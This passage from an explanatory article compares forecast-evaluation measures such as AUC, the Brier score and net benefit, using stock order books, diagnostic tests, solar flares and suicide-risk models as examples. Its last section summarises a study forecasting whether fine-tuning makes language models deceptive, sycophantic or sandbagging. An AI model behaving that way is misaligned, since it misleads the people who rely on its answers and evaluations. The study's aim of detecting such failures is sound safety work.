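| Cisco | 2.73 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 28% |
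| Oracle | 2.25 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 22% |
| Google | 0.54 | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 2% |
| Amazon | 0.85 | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.237 | 0.235 | 6% |
| Tesla | 0.60 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 3% |
| Priceline | 0.50 | 0.592 | 0.583 | 0.244 | 0.245 | 2% |
| Netflix | 0.65 | 0.616 | 0.627 | 0.240 | 0.239 | 4% |

The forecasts beat a constant 50% on both measures for all ten stocks, but by much more for the large-tick stocks at the top of the table. Gould and Bonart attribute this difference to how prices move. Large-tick stocks had average spreads of 1.2 to 1.5 cents, so there was rarely room for a new order between the bid and the ask, and the price usually moved only when a queue ran out. The average spread was about 20 cents for Amazon and $1.11 for Priceline. A trader can place an order inside a spread that wide and move the mid price at once, however long the queues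 are.

The queues for small-tick stocks are also less informative because they are so short that a single order can empty them. They averaged between 80 and 205 shares, compared with thousands for the large-tick stocks, because a trader who wants to be first in line can offer one cent more at little cost.

Averaged over the ten stocks, the AUC was 0.693 on the training data and 0.692 on the test data, and the mean squared residual was 0.217 on both. Gould and Bonart correctly conclude that the model did not overfit, but a model with only two coefficients could hardly have done so. By the rule of thumb for regressions on noise, fitting two coefficients to 20,160 cases would separate the training and test residuals by about 0.00005, which is too small to show at three decimal places.

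The AUC is even less useful for detecting overfitting here. With only one input, any positive slope puts the forecasts in the same order as the input, so the AUC would be the same for a slope of 0.5 or 5. Fitting could affect it only by getting the sign wrong. The training and test AUCs differ because of which cases landed in which set. The largest difference, Microsoft's drop from 0.781 to 0.762, is about 2.5 standard errors, and with ten stocks a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

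### Strong evidence of a small improvement

Google's test AUC of 0.581 leaves no real doubt that the imbalance contains information about the next price move. With about 2,520 moves in each direction, the standard error for a forecaster with no skill is 0.008, so 0.581 is about ten standard errors above 0.5. Yet the mean squared residual was 0.246, only 1.6% below the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast.

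The number of standard errors measures how sure we can be that there is a signal, and it grows with the amount of data. With 504 test cases, the same AUC would be about three standard errors above 0.5, and with 504,000 it would be about a hundred. The improvement in the residual would be 1.6% in each case, because more test cases don't make the forecasts better.

The improvement is small because the forecasts stay close to 50%. If they were calibrated and evenly spread, an AUC of 0.581 would mean that they ran from about 38% to 62%, and the residual depends on the squares of these small distances from 50%. The fall of 0.004 is about four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

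Gould and Bonart also express the gains as percentages of the null's scores. AUC improves by 16% for Google and 52% for Microsoft, so the signal for Google looks about a third as strong as the one for Microsoft. The mean squared residual improves by 1.6% for Google and 21% for Microsoft, so by that measure Google's signal looks less than a tenth as strong.

### Are the forecasts calibrated?

Gould and Bonart didn't report a calibration test, but their published scores allow a rough one. If forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread around 50%, the mean squared residual determines the AUC. The calculated values below come from applying that formula to the published test residuals and are not the paper's own results.

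| Stock | Mean squared residual, test | AUC calculated from it | AUC reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.198 | 0.763 | 0.762 |
| Intel | 0.183 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| Micron | 0.202 | 0.753 | 0.752 |
| Cisco | 0.180 | 0.806 | 0.805 |
| Oracle | 0.195 | 0.771 | 0.770 |
| Google | 0.246 | 0.573 | 0.581 |
| Amazon | 0.235 | 0.641 | 0.642 |
| Tesla | 0.243 | 0.597 | 0.602 |
| Priceline | 0.245 | 0.582 | 0.583 |
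| Netflix | 0.239 | 0.621 | 0.627 |

For the large-tick stocks, the calculated and reported values are within about 0.001 of each other. This suggests good calibration, because serious miscalibration would have raised the residual without changing the AUC, but it doesn't prove it, because the forecasts may not be evenly spread. If Microsoft's forecasts had a bell-shaped distribution instead, calibrated forecasts with the same AUC would have a mean squared residual of about 0.196. The reported 0.198 would then be consistent with forecast errors of about four percentage points.

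The reported AUCs for Google, Tesla and Netflix are slightly higher than the calculated ones. An even spread gives the highest AUC that calibrated forecasts can have at a given residual, so the higher AUCs could be a sign of miscalibration. However, the differences are no larger than one standard error, and rounding in the published residuals accounts for part of them.

Gould and Bonart also tried local logistic regression, which gives a more direct sign of miscalibration at the extremes. This method fits a separate curve around each value of the imbalance, giving the most weight to nearby cases. For large-tick stocks, the result is steep when the queues are nearly equal and flattens beyond an imbalance of about 0.25 in either direction. When nearly all the waiting shares are at the bid, it puts the chance of an upward move at about 80% to 90%, while the coefficients of the simple model imply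 89% to 94%. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, found a similar flattening in a related measure, the imbalance between recent buying and selling.

Correcting the extremes with the flexible curve never changed a test AUC or a test residual by more than 0.001. This is partly because extreme imbalances are uncommon, and partly because an error of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the residual where it occurs.

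For four of the five small-tick stocks, the flexible curve had dips. If the dips are real, a stronger lean towards buyers sometimes makes an upward move less likely. Gould and Bonart found this puzzling but argued that it wasn't overfitting, because the training and test scores were similar. That argument is weak. The simple curve, which has no dips, scored the same on the test data, so the scores can't show whether the dips are real.

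### Random and chronological splits

A random split puts about 80 of each day's 100 cases in the training data and the other 20 in the test data. The test then measures how well the model forecasts other moments on days it has already learned from. A trader needs forecasts for tomorrow, so a chronological split is closer to the trader's problem. *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction* (2026), for example, uses ten days of data on five Finnish stocks. It trains models on the earlier days and tests them on the next day, and does this nine times with a longer training period each time. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk also leave a gap between the training and test periods, so that slowly changing conditions don't carry over from one to the other.

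A random split can be badly misleading with a flexible model, because the training data includes moments shortly before and after each test case, and a model with many inputs can learn the peculiarities of that hour. Gould and Bonart's model has only two coefficients, so it can't do this. The remaining risk is that the relationship changes over time, which a random split can't detect because the training and test sets both cover the whole year.

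A moderate change in the slope would raise the residual only slightly. Suppose the true slope for a stock fell from 2.5 to 2 after the model was fitted. At an imbalance of 0.5, the model would forecast 78% when the true chance was 73%, which adds about 0.002 to the residual. The large-tick forecasts improve on 0.25 by about 0.05, so they would still be well below it. For a small-tick stock such as Google, the improvement is only 0.004, but its curve is flatter, so the same proportional change would also add less to the residual.

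Later studies suggest that the direction of the relationship is stable. *Multi-dimensional queue-reactive model and signal-driven models* (2025) uses data on two French banks, BNP Paribas and Société Générale, from February 2022, and finds that the price is likely to fall soon when more shares are waiting at the ask than at the bid. Briola, Bartolucci and Aste (2025), in *Deep limit order book forecasting*, applied much more complex models to Nasdaq stocks and found that the models' performance depends on how each stock trades. In slides from the same year, Bartolucci summarises this as a dependence on tick size, which fits the difference between Microsoft and Google. These studies don't show how a curve fitted to 2014 data would have scored on 2015 data.

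*OpenMarket* (2026), a dataset on short-term price forecasts, covers contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on whether a price will go up or down. On the training data, a logistic model seemed to rank the cases better than the market's own prices did. That advantage disappeared in a chronological test on 355,814 cases outside the training data, where the model had an AUC of 0.838 and a mean squared residual of 0.165, while the market price, read as a probability, had 0.841 and 0.163.

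A trader gains nothing from that model, because it does slightly worse than the market price, which anyone can read for free. Its skill against a constant 50% would still be 34%, which looks excellent. Every trader can also see the queue imbalance, so it is unclear how much a forecast based on it adds to what traders already know. *Calibration of Passive Market Impact with a Queue-Sensitive Propagator Model* (2026), which models how much prices respond to trades, found that adding the imbalance to a model that already used the length of the queue raised the share of variation explained on test data only from 46.9% to 47.4%.

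### The most confident forecasts

The published scores are averages over all test cases, including the many moments when the queues are nearly equal and the forecast is close to 50%. A trader can ignore those moments and wait for a strong imbalance. Gould and Bonart expect their forecasts to do considerably better on cases of strong imbalance alone, but don't report those scores.

If the forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread, the most confident tenth for Microsoft would have a mean squared residual of about 0.11, compared with 0.198 overall. For Google, the most confident tenth would still have one of about 0.237. *UQ-LOB* (2026) reports separate scores for different shares of the cases, selected by signal-to-noise ratio. Its model uses the queue imbalance among other inputs. A trader who acts on fewer cases has fewer chances to profit, so a better average score may not mean more total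 profit.

### Why good forecasts can lose money

Neither measure includes the cost of trading, which can be larger than a short-term price move. In the earlier example, the bid was $40.00 and the ask was $40.01. A trader who correctly predicts that both will rise by one cent can buy at $40.01 and then sell at the new bid, which is also $40.01, so they earn nothing even before fees. If both prices fall by one cent instead, the trader loses two cents per share by selling at the new bid of $39.99.

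Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, measured these costs in the main Bitcoin futures market on the Binance exchange. They used the same definition of imbalance and traded in its direction whenever it was stronger than 0.5. Buying and selling immediately at the available prices earned about 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percent) per round trip before fees. Binance charges even its best customers 1.5 basis points for each of the two trades, so the 18,927 trades lost about 2 basis points on average.

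A trader can avoid that fee by placing an order that waits in the queue, and Binance pays its best customers a small rebate for doing so. Albers and colleagues placed 232,897 real orders of the minimum size over one week to see what happens to them. All the waiting buy orders trade if the price falls through them, but those still in the queue do not trade if it rises. The trader therefore tends to trade when the forecast was wrong and miss the trade when it was right. Using the imbalance to time waiting orders lost 0.47 basis points per round trip after the rebate, slightly more than the 0.43 lost by ignoring the imbalance.

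AUC and the mean squared residual count every case equally, so they don't detect this selection. In response, Albers and colleagues built a second model to predict when the imbalance would point the wrong way and a waiting order would profit. It used 173 inputs and was trained on the first half of the week and tested on the second. Only about 15% of the orders in their data were of this kind, so a forecaster who always said "no" would be right about 85% of the time but never trade. Placing orders only when the model gave at least a 24% chance produced an average gain of 0.71 basis points per round trip. However, they reported results for many cut-offs on the same few days of test data, and they warn that the performance is unlikely to last with larger orders.

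Other researchers disagree about whether richer models can overcome the costs. Briola and colleagues found that high forecasting power doesn't necessarily produce usable trading signals. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk are more optimistic. Their model uses many features of the order book and recent trades to forecast the prices of five cryptocurrencies three seconds ahead, and they report that it remained tradable when they simulated trading at past prices. Such a simulation has to assume how the market would have reacted to the trader's orders, so Albers and colleagues placed real orders.

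Gould and Bonart suggest that even the 2% improvement for Google could be valuable, because trading firms spend huge sums on tiny gains. This is most plausible for someone who has to trade anyway. A pension fund that has already decided to buy shares will pay the spread and the fees with or without a forecast, and can use the imbalance to decide whether to buy now or wait a moment.

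## Tests on rare events and unequal outcomes

Share prices rise about as often as they fall, so knowing the base rate doesn't help a forecaster beat a constant 50%. It does help with most diseases, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, worked through a case in which 20% of patients have the disease. At that rate, always forecasting 0 (declaring everyone healthy) has a mean squared residual of 0.20, which beats the 0.25 of a constant 50%, although its AUC is only 0.5.

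Some researchers use 0.25 as the benchmark even when outcomes are unlikely to be evenly split. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders*, which tests a tool for estimating the risk that a sex offender will reoffend, calls a Brier score of 0.25 "indicative for random chance". That benchmark is easy to beat if few offenders reoffend.

### Two tests with the same AUC

Assel and colleagues compare two tests for a disease. The first has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, so it flags 95% of sick patients and clears half of the healthy ones. The second has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. Both have an AUC of 0.725. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are sick, the sensitive test misses 10 sick patients and wrongly flags 400 healthy ones. The specific test misses 100 and wrongly flags 40.

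If a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as 0%, the mean squared residual is the share of mistakes, which is 0.41 for the sensitive test and 0.14 for the specific one. Despite its AUC, the sensitive test therefore does far worse than a constant 50%, which scores 0.25.

Most of the 0.41 comes from treating a positive result as certain. Only 190 of the 590 patients who test positive are sick (32%), as are 10 of the 410 who test negative (2.4%). Forecasting 32% and 2.4% instead lowers the score to 0.139 and leaves the AUC unchanged. The same correction changes the specific test's forecasts to 71% and 12% and its score to 0.117. Both tests now beat the base-rate forecast, which scores 0.16, but the specific test still has the better score.

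A doctor might well prefer the sensitive test. Assel and colleagues give the example of a cancer surgeon deciding whether to also remove nearby lymph nodes. Removing them needlessly does little harm, but leaving cancer behind leads to a recurrence. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the sensitive test's mistakes are as bad as 10 × 19 + 400 = 590 unnecessary treatments, and the specific test's are as bad as 100 × 19 + 40 = 1,940.

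### Net benefit

Assel and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which builds in this trade-off. It starts from a threshold $t$, the lowest risk at which a patient should have the treatment. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold is 5%, because at that risk there are 19 healthy patients for every sick one. Then

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{TP} - \text{FP}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

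Here TP is the share of all patients who are sick and get treated, and FP is the share who are healthy and get treated. The hit rate and false alarm rate are instead shares of the sick and of the healthy, respectively. At a threshold of 5%, each unnecessary treatment cancels one nineteenth of a correct one, so the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.190 − 0.400/19, or 0.169. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and perfect decisions have a net benefit equal to the base rate.

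| Forecaster | AUC | Mean squared residual | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test, read as 0 or 1 | 0.725 | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test, read as 0 or 1 | 0.725 | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Calls everyone healthy | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls everyone sick | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Always says 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.158 | 0 |

The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the definition. A risk of 50% is above both thresholds, so a doctor who believed the constant forecast would treat everyone. At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone is much better than treating nobody, even though calling everyone healthy has the better mean squared residual.

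Treating everyone is also better than following the specific test, which has a net benefit of 0.098 if the doctor acts on its result. A patient who tests negative still has a 12% chance of being sick, so a doctor with a 5% threshold should treat them anyway. A doctor who knew the calibrated risks would ignore the test, treat everyone and get a net benefit of 0.158.

### Why the specific test has the better Brier score

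The mean squared residual is an average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With their results read as forecasts of 0 or 1, the two tests are equally good at a threshold of 20%. The sensitive test is better below that threshold and the specific test above it. Four fifths of the thresholds are above 20%, so the average favours the specific test, even for a surgeon who would never use a threshold that high.

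Assel and colleagues found a similar problem with miscalibrated models. They took a calibrated model with an AUC of 0.75 and made two versions of it, one that multiplied every patient's odds of disease by about 2.7 and one that divided them by the same amount. A patient with a true risk of 20% gets a forecast of 40% from the first and 8% from the second. The error is larger in percentage points when the forecast is too high, so the overestimating version has the worse mean squared residual, 0.171 against 0.154. At a threshold of 5%, however, the overestimating version has the better net benefit, 0.158 against 0.148, because it leaves fewer sick patients untreated.

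Even the calibrated model had a net benefit of 0.160 at that threshold, barely more than the 0.158 from treating everyone. When the disease is this common and the treatment this harmless, a model can improve decisions only slightly.

They also cite a published comparison of rules for diagnosing Zika. A rule with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity, even though the second rule would miss most infections.

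### Replies to the criticism

Assel and colleagues' criticism is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They use Brier scores themselves in the early stages of building models, and object only to using them to decide whether doctors should adopt a test. Hoessly similarly distinguishes accurate probabilities from clinical usefulness, and recommends reporting a measure such as net benefit alongside the Brier score.

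Hoessly lists as a misconception the idea that a model is useless if its score is close to the base-rate forecast's. This matters especially for rare events. In the osteoporosis simulation, where the base rate is 7%, even the perfect forecasts have a median score of 0.054, close to the base-rate forecast's 0.065. Measured against a constant 50%, the perfect forecasts have a skill of 78% and the base-rate forecast has 74%, so that comparison hardly separates them.

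A low mean squared residual (Brier score) does not show good calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives everyone a 5% risk of a disease that 1% of people have. The forecasts are five times too high, but the mean squared residual is only 0.0115.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* answers Assel and colleagues with a Brier score restricted to plausible thresholds. For thresholds from 5% to 20%, the analyst raises every forecast below 5% to 5%, lowers every forecast above 20% to 20%, and calculates the mean squared residual. The analyst then subtracts the score that perfect forecasts of 0 and 1 would get after the same adjustment, and divides the result by the width of the range. In the example above, the sensitive test now scores best at 0.118, followed by the specific test at 0.185, a constant 50% at 0.200 and calling everyone healthy at 0.350.

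The paper also applies the method to tamoxifen, a drug used to prevent breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about whether the risk threshold for offering it should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Three models each had an ordinary Brier score of 0.0263, while a fourth, trained for a 2% threshold, had 0.0415. When the comparison covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the fourth model did best, with a score 18% lower than the others. Someone choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

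Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, also accept the criticism, but they give more weight to likely thresholds instead of excluding the rest. They argue that patients want treatment at different levels of risk. A young cancer patient might want surgery at a 10% risk of progression and an older one only at 20%, so a forecast of 15% should lead to surgery for the younger patient but not the older one. Net benefit at a single threshold assumes that everyone makes the same trade-off.

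In their simulations, with a million cases and a base rate of 50%, two calibrated models had the same AUC (0.831) and the same mean squared residual (about 0.157). Neither measure reflected the difference in the models' net benefits at a threshold of 30%, which were 0.327 and 0.384. A third model exaggerated the second's forecasts, moving those above 30% up and those below 30% down. No forecast crossed the threshold, so the net benefit was still 0.384, but the skill relative to always forecasting the base rate fell from 37% to 29%. Net benefit at one threshold can't detect that kind of miscalibration, which could harm a patient with a different threshold.

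### Solar flares

Solar flares can disrupt communications on Earth, and several organisations publish the probability of one on the following day. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared such forecasts for 2016 and 2017. For flares of class C1.0 or stronger, they used 577 days, of which 30.3% had a flare. Always forecasting that rate scores 0.211. They looked closely at four of the nine forecasters:

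| Forecaster | Mean squared residual | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 42% | 32% | 0.073 | 0.006 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 31% | 19% | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| ASSA (Korea) | 0.184 | 26% | 13% | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 23% | 9% | 0.052 | 0.034 |

All four forecasters beat both null forecasters, and NOAA is the best on every measure, but the order of the other three depends on the measure. ASSA is last by ROC curve, with MCSTAT roughly level with SIDC, but MCSTAT has the worst mean squared residual because its probabilities are poorly calibrated. If MCSTAT and ASSA were both recalibrated with hindsight, their mean squared residuals would be 0.159 and 0.176.

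The choice between MCSTAT and ASSA also depends on the user. MCSTAT's forecasts lead to better decisions for users who act at probabilities up to about 30%, and ASSA's for users who act only above 50%. A satellite operator who takes precautions at a 10% risk would therefore do better with MCSTAT, even though MCSTAT has the worse average score. ASSA also has an infinitely bad logarithmic score, the kind Jewson favours, because it gave a probability of zero to something that happened.

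Class M1.0 flares are at least ten times as strong as the weakest C1.0 flares, and much rarer. They occurred on 3.5% of the 431 days in that comparison, so a constant forecast of 0% would have a mean squared residual of 0.035. NICT, which issued only forecasts of 0 or 1, had the lowest mean squared residual of the 17 forecasters. Its logarithmic score was infinitely bad, and most of the other forecasters did worse on that score than a constant forecast of the base rate.

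These rankings are based on only about 15 days with a flare. For a forecaster that gives only probabilities of 0 or 1, one more missed flare would add 0.0023 to the mean squared residual, which is 7% of the score for always forecasting 0.

### How many events are enough?

Minus's finding that the reliability of AUC depends on the number of events now has more detailed support. In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) started from records of about 3.1 million mental health patients, of whom 0.92% attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit. They simulated outcomes from these records at event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%, and trained models with 149 predictors on samples of 5,000 to 1,000,000 patients. They repeated each setting 2,500 times and compared the cross-validated scores with the models' performance on 1.6 million other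 cases.

The cross-validated AUC was biased when there were few events. At every event rate tested, the bias was close to zero with about 1,000 events or more, and the usual 95% confidence intervals became reliable at about the same number of events. At an event rate of 0.46%, a study needs more than 200,000 patients to get 1,000 events.

The variance of AUC also fell as the number of events rose. The published figures for the hit rate show the pattern clearly. These are the widths of the 95% intervals when a logistic regression flags the riskiest 10% of patients:

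| Events | Width in the smaller sample | Width in a sample twice as large, at half the event rate |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.351 (5,000 patients) | 0.307 (10,000 patients) |
| 92 | 0.243 (5,000) | 0.235 (10,000) |
| 460 | 0.099 (50,000) | 0.090 (100,000) |
| 919 | 0.067 (50,000) | 0.065 (100,000) |

Doubling the number of patients without adding events hardly narrows the interval for the AUC. By contrast, for a given number of patients, the Brier score's bias and the reliability of its intervals depended partly on the event rate, although the bias shrank and the intervals became more reliable as the number of events grew.

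Having too few events also makes the model itself worse. With 5,000 patients and 23 events, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.533 on the other cases and a Brier score of 0.015, more than three times the base-rate forecast's 0.0046. Its skill against a constant 50% would still be 94%. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, had an AUC of 0.817 with the same amount of data. The figure of 1,000 events is therefore not a general rule, and Minus and colleagues note that fewer might be enough with stronger predictors.

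Good forecasts of rare events can also look unimpressive by the mean squared residual, or Brier score. Among a million patients, of whom 0.92% attempted suicide, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.855 and a Brier score of 0.008, compared with 0.009 for the base-rate forecast. But about a quarter of the patients in the 1% with the highest predicted risk attempted suicide, and they accounted for 27% of all attempts. A clinic with time to call only a few patients would find that very useful.

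Many medical studies are far smaller. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which the median sample was 1,250 patients and a quarter of the samples had 353 or fewer. If 7% of patients had the disease, a sample of 1,250 would include about 88 patients with it, and a sample of 353 would include about 25.

### What medical guidance recommends

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Vickers, one of the critics of the Brier score, is among the authors. They recommend always reporting four things:

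- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares the forecasts with how often the event happened
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, plotted over a range of reasonable thresholds
- a plot of the forecasts, shown separately for patients who had the event and patients who didn't

The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same four recommendations, which don't include the Brier score. Van Calster and colleagues consider the Brier score useful for comparing models on the same data, but generally less informative than separate measures of calibration and discrimination.

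They reject the common claim that AUC is misleading for rare events. In their view, AUC has a clear meaning as a measure of ranking, and a disease's rarity doesn't determine how bad it is to miss. They advise against a popular replacement, the area under the precision-recall curve. That curve plots the share of flagged patients who are sick against the share of sick patients who are flagged, so it ignores healthy patients whom the model correctly clears. On sample size, they cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, and more recent methods that calculate the number needed for a particular model.

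One example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, and the AUC was 0.91. Calibration was worse, with 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, using ADNEX would send 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones for advanced surgery, a net benefit of 0.443. A constant 50% forecast would send all 894 women for surgery, a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to treating about 14 more malignant tumours per 1,000 women with no more unnecessary surgery.

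## An experiment on predicting misalignment in language models

Most of the tests described so far use new cases of a familiar kind, such as more patients or more price changes for the same stocks. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts about systems that were not used to build the forecaster. The forecasts are about whether further training will make a language model misbehave. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it on extra examples to give it new skills or habits, and this can have side effects. For instance, training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Developers normally find such problems by testing the model afterwards. A reliable forecast would let them fix the data before training.

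### Cases and labels

Each case combines a model, a dataset and a failure mode, which is a kind of misbehaviour such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the failure more common. There are more than 5,000 cases, drawn from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

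Ten of the datasets contain 1,000 answers written to show one failure in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. Six contain only harmless questions and answers. The other sixteen are samples from two real collections of training examples. In ten of these samples, bad answers make up 10% to 50% of the examples.

To set the yes-or-no label, Chen and colleagues gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, before and after training, and sampled 20 answers to each question. One of the four options shows the failure. In a question about sycophancy, a user suggests that putting their entire savings into high-risk investments would be smart, and the bad option praises their instinct. The label is 1 if the share of bad answers rises by a statistically significant amount that is also larger than a threshold based on how much the same model's answers shifted after training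 on harmless data. The threshold is needed because, with 200 questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be significant.

In about one in seven of the test cases where the answer was "yes", the rise was less than two percentage points. Excluding these cases raises the best forecaster's AUC from 0.80 to 0.83, which suggests that they are mostly noise.

### Holding out whole models and datasets

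The test cases pair new models with new datasets. Chen and colleagues held out the five models with the highest scores on an index of general ability, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and fitted their forecasters on the twelve weaker ones. They also held out nine datasets. This left 2,336 training cases and 426 test cases.

Holding out random cases would have been a much easier test. Training one model on one dataset produces up to 16 cases, one for each failure mode, and a dataset that causes one failure usually causes many. A random split would put most of those cases in the forecaster's training data. The forecaster could then predict that GPT-4.1 developed an eleventh failure after training on a certain dataset because it had developed ten others, without learning why the dataset was harmful. A developer with a new model and a new dataset has no such results, so this method would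 not help them.

A smaller validation set, which Chen and colleagues used for design choices, gives some idea of how much this matters. It pairs three new datasets with the weaker models already used for training. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.92 on this set, and more flexible methods reached 0.95. On the test set, where the models were also new, logistic regression fell to 0.79 and the flexible methods to between 0.74 and 0.77. The easier validation set therefore overstated how well every method would do on the test set and ranked them in the wrong order. Some of the drop may be due to the datasets, since three is a small sample. Chen and colleagues chose the method by instead holding out each of the twelve training models in turn, and logistic regression came first.

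The 426 test cases are less varied than you might expect from their number. They come from only 27 training runs, and six of the nine datasets are versions of one collection of conversations, UltraChat. The only failures deliberately planted in the test datasets are sycophancy and sandbagging.

### The forecasters

In the simplest method, a language model receives 100 examples from the dataset and descriptions of the target model and the failure, and outputs a probability. In one variation, the target model forecasts its own behaviour. In another, the forecaster also receives the results of training weaker models on the same data. Chen and colleagues also trained an open model, Inkling, to make forecasts. One version learned from the outcomes of the training cases, and another from samples of Inkling's own written reasoning that had led to good forecasts.

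Their main proposal, the decomposed forecaster, combines four numbers:

- how often this failure emerged in the training cases
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards whichever of the 16 failures it encourages most, which they use as a sign of broad harm
- how often the target model already chooses the bad answers before the training

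The second and third come from inspecting the data. One AI model samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. Another model uses the report to give the dataset a coherence score from 0 to 100 for each failure. The highest of these scores is the measure of broad harm.

A logistic regression turns the four numbers into a probability. The forecast is 12% when all four are at their training averages. It rises to 48% when the two scores for the data are each one standard deviation higher, and to 71% when the failure is also one standard deviation more common than average.

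### Scores

Of the 426 test cases, 95 had the outcome "yes", a base rate of 22.3%. Always forecasting that rate would give a mean squared residual of 0.173, well below the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A forecaster wouldn't know the test cases' rate in advance, but always forecasting the training cases' rate of 24.6% would do almost as well, at 0.174.

The fourth column of the table gives the highest mean squared residual that a calibrated forecaster with the same AUC could have, apart from chance variation. It comes from the earlier formulas for calibrated forecasts, adjusted to this base rate.

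| Forecaster | Mean squared residual | AUC | Highest residual if calibrated | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.134 | 0.801 | 0.141 | 46% | 23% |
| Each failure's rate in the training cases | 0.153 | 0.713 | 0.157 | 39% | 12% |
| Inkling, trained on outcomes | 0.165 | 0.682 | 0.161 | 34% | 5% |
| Always the base rate | 0.173 | 0.5 | 0.173 | 31% | 0% |
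| Inkling, trained on reasoning | 0.177 | 0.542 | 0.173 | 29% | -2% |
| Inkling, untrained | 0.190 | 0.553 | 0.172 | 24% | -10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.206 | 0.785 | 0.144 | 18% | -19% |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.173 | 0% | -44% |

Every method in the table beats a constant 50%, which scores 0.25, but only three beat the base rate. The untrained Inkling beats 0.25 simply because it tends to give low probabilities, although its AUC of 0.553 is within two standard errors of 0.5.

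Chen and colleagues tested 17 leading language models with the simplest method. Their AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Models forecasting their own behaviour had an AUC of 0.448, but chance could explain why it was below 0.5. Providing a table of results from weaker models raised the AUCs of three leading models from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. But those results exist only if somebody has already trained other models on the same data, which is expensive.

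### Balanced accuracy

The third measure is the share of correct yes-or-no calls. On the original test set, someone who always said "no" would be right 78% of the time, so Chen and colleagues drew a new set in which half of the outcomes were "yes". They used the validation cases to choose each forecaster's threshold. Apart from random variation in the draw, this balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of "no" cases that the forecaster calls correctly. A forecaster who always gives the same answer gets 50%.

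The decomposed forecaster got 69.7%, the best of any method. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%, no better than a constant answer.

A balanced accuracy of 69.7% would be less impressive to someone acting on the warnings. If the forecaster were equally accurate on failures and non-failures, it would correctly flag 66 of the 95 failures among the original 426 cases but also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 40% of its warnings would be right.

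### Why the measures disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol

The decomposed forecaster is best on all three measures. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks the cases almost as well, with the second-highest AUC in the table, but it has the worst Brier score of any method there except a constant 50%.

Calibration explains the difference. A calibrated forecaster with Sol's AUC would score 0.144 or lower, so at least 0.062 of Sol's 0.206 comes from miscalibration. That is equivalent to a typical error of about 25 percentage points. Sol would have scored much better by simply repeating one of the four numbers, the failure's rate in the training cases.

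Chen and colleagues conclude that the calibration comes from the fitted logistic regression rather than from the four numbers. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a language model is a poor way to combine the numbers. The regression was fitted to 2,336 outcomes, while Sol had only a description of how the labels were set. Recalibrating Sol's forecasts on the training cases might remove much of the gap between the two.

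Inkling's two training methods also affected the measures differently. Training on reasoning improved the Brier score from 0.190 to 0.177 but didn't improve the AUC, so it seems to have made the sizes of Inkling's probabilities more accurate without making Inkling better at recognising dangerous data. Training on outcomes improved both measures. Chen and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair to training on reasoning. They kept only reasoning that led to a good forecast, and because Inkling usually predicted no failure, this discarded most of the "yes" cases. Only 12% of the remaining examples were "yes", about half the natural rate.

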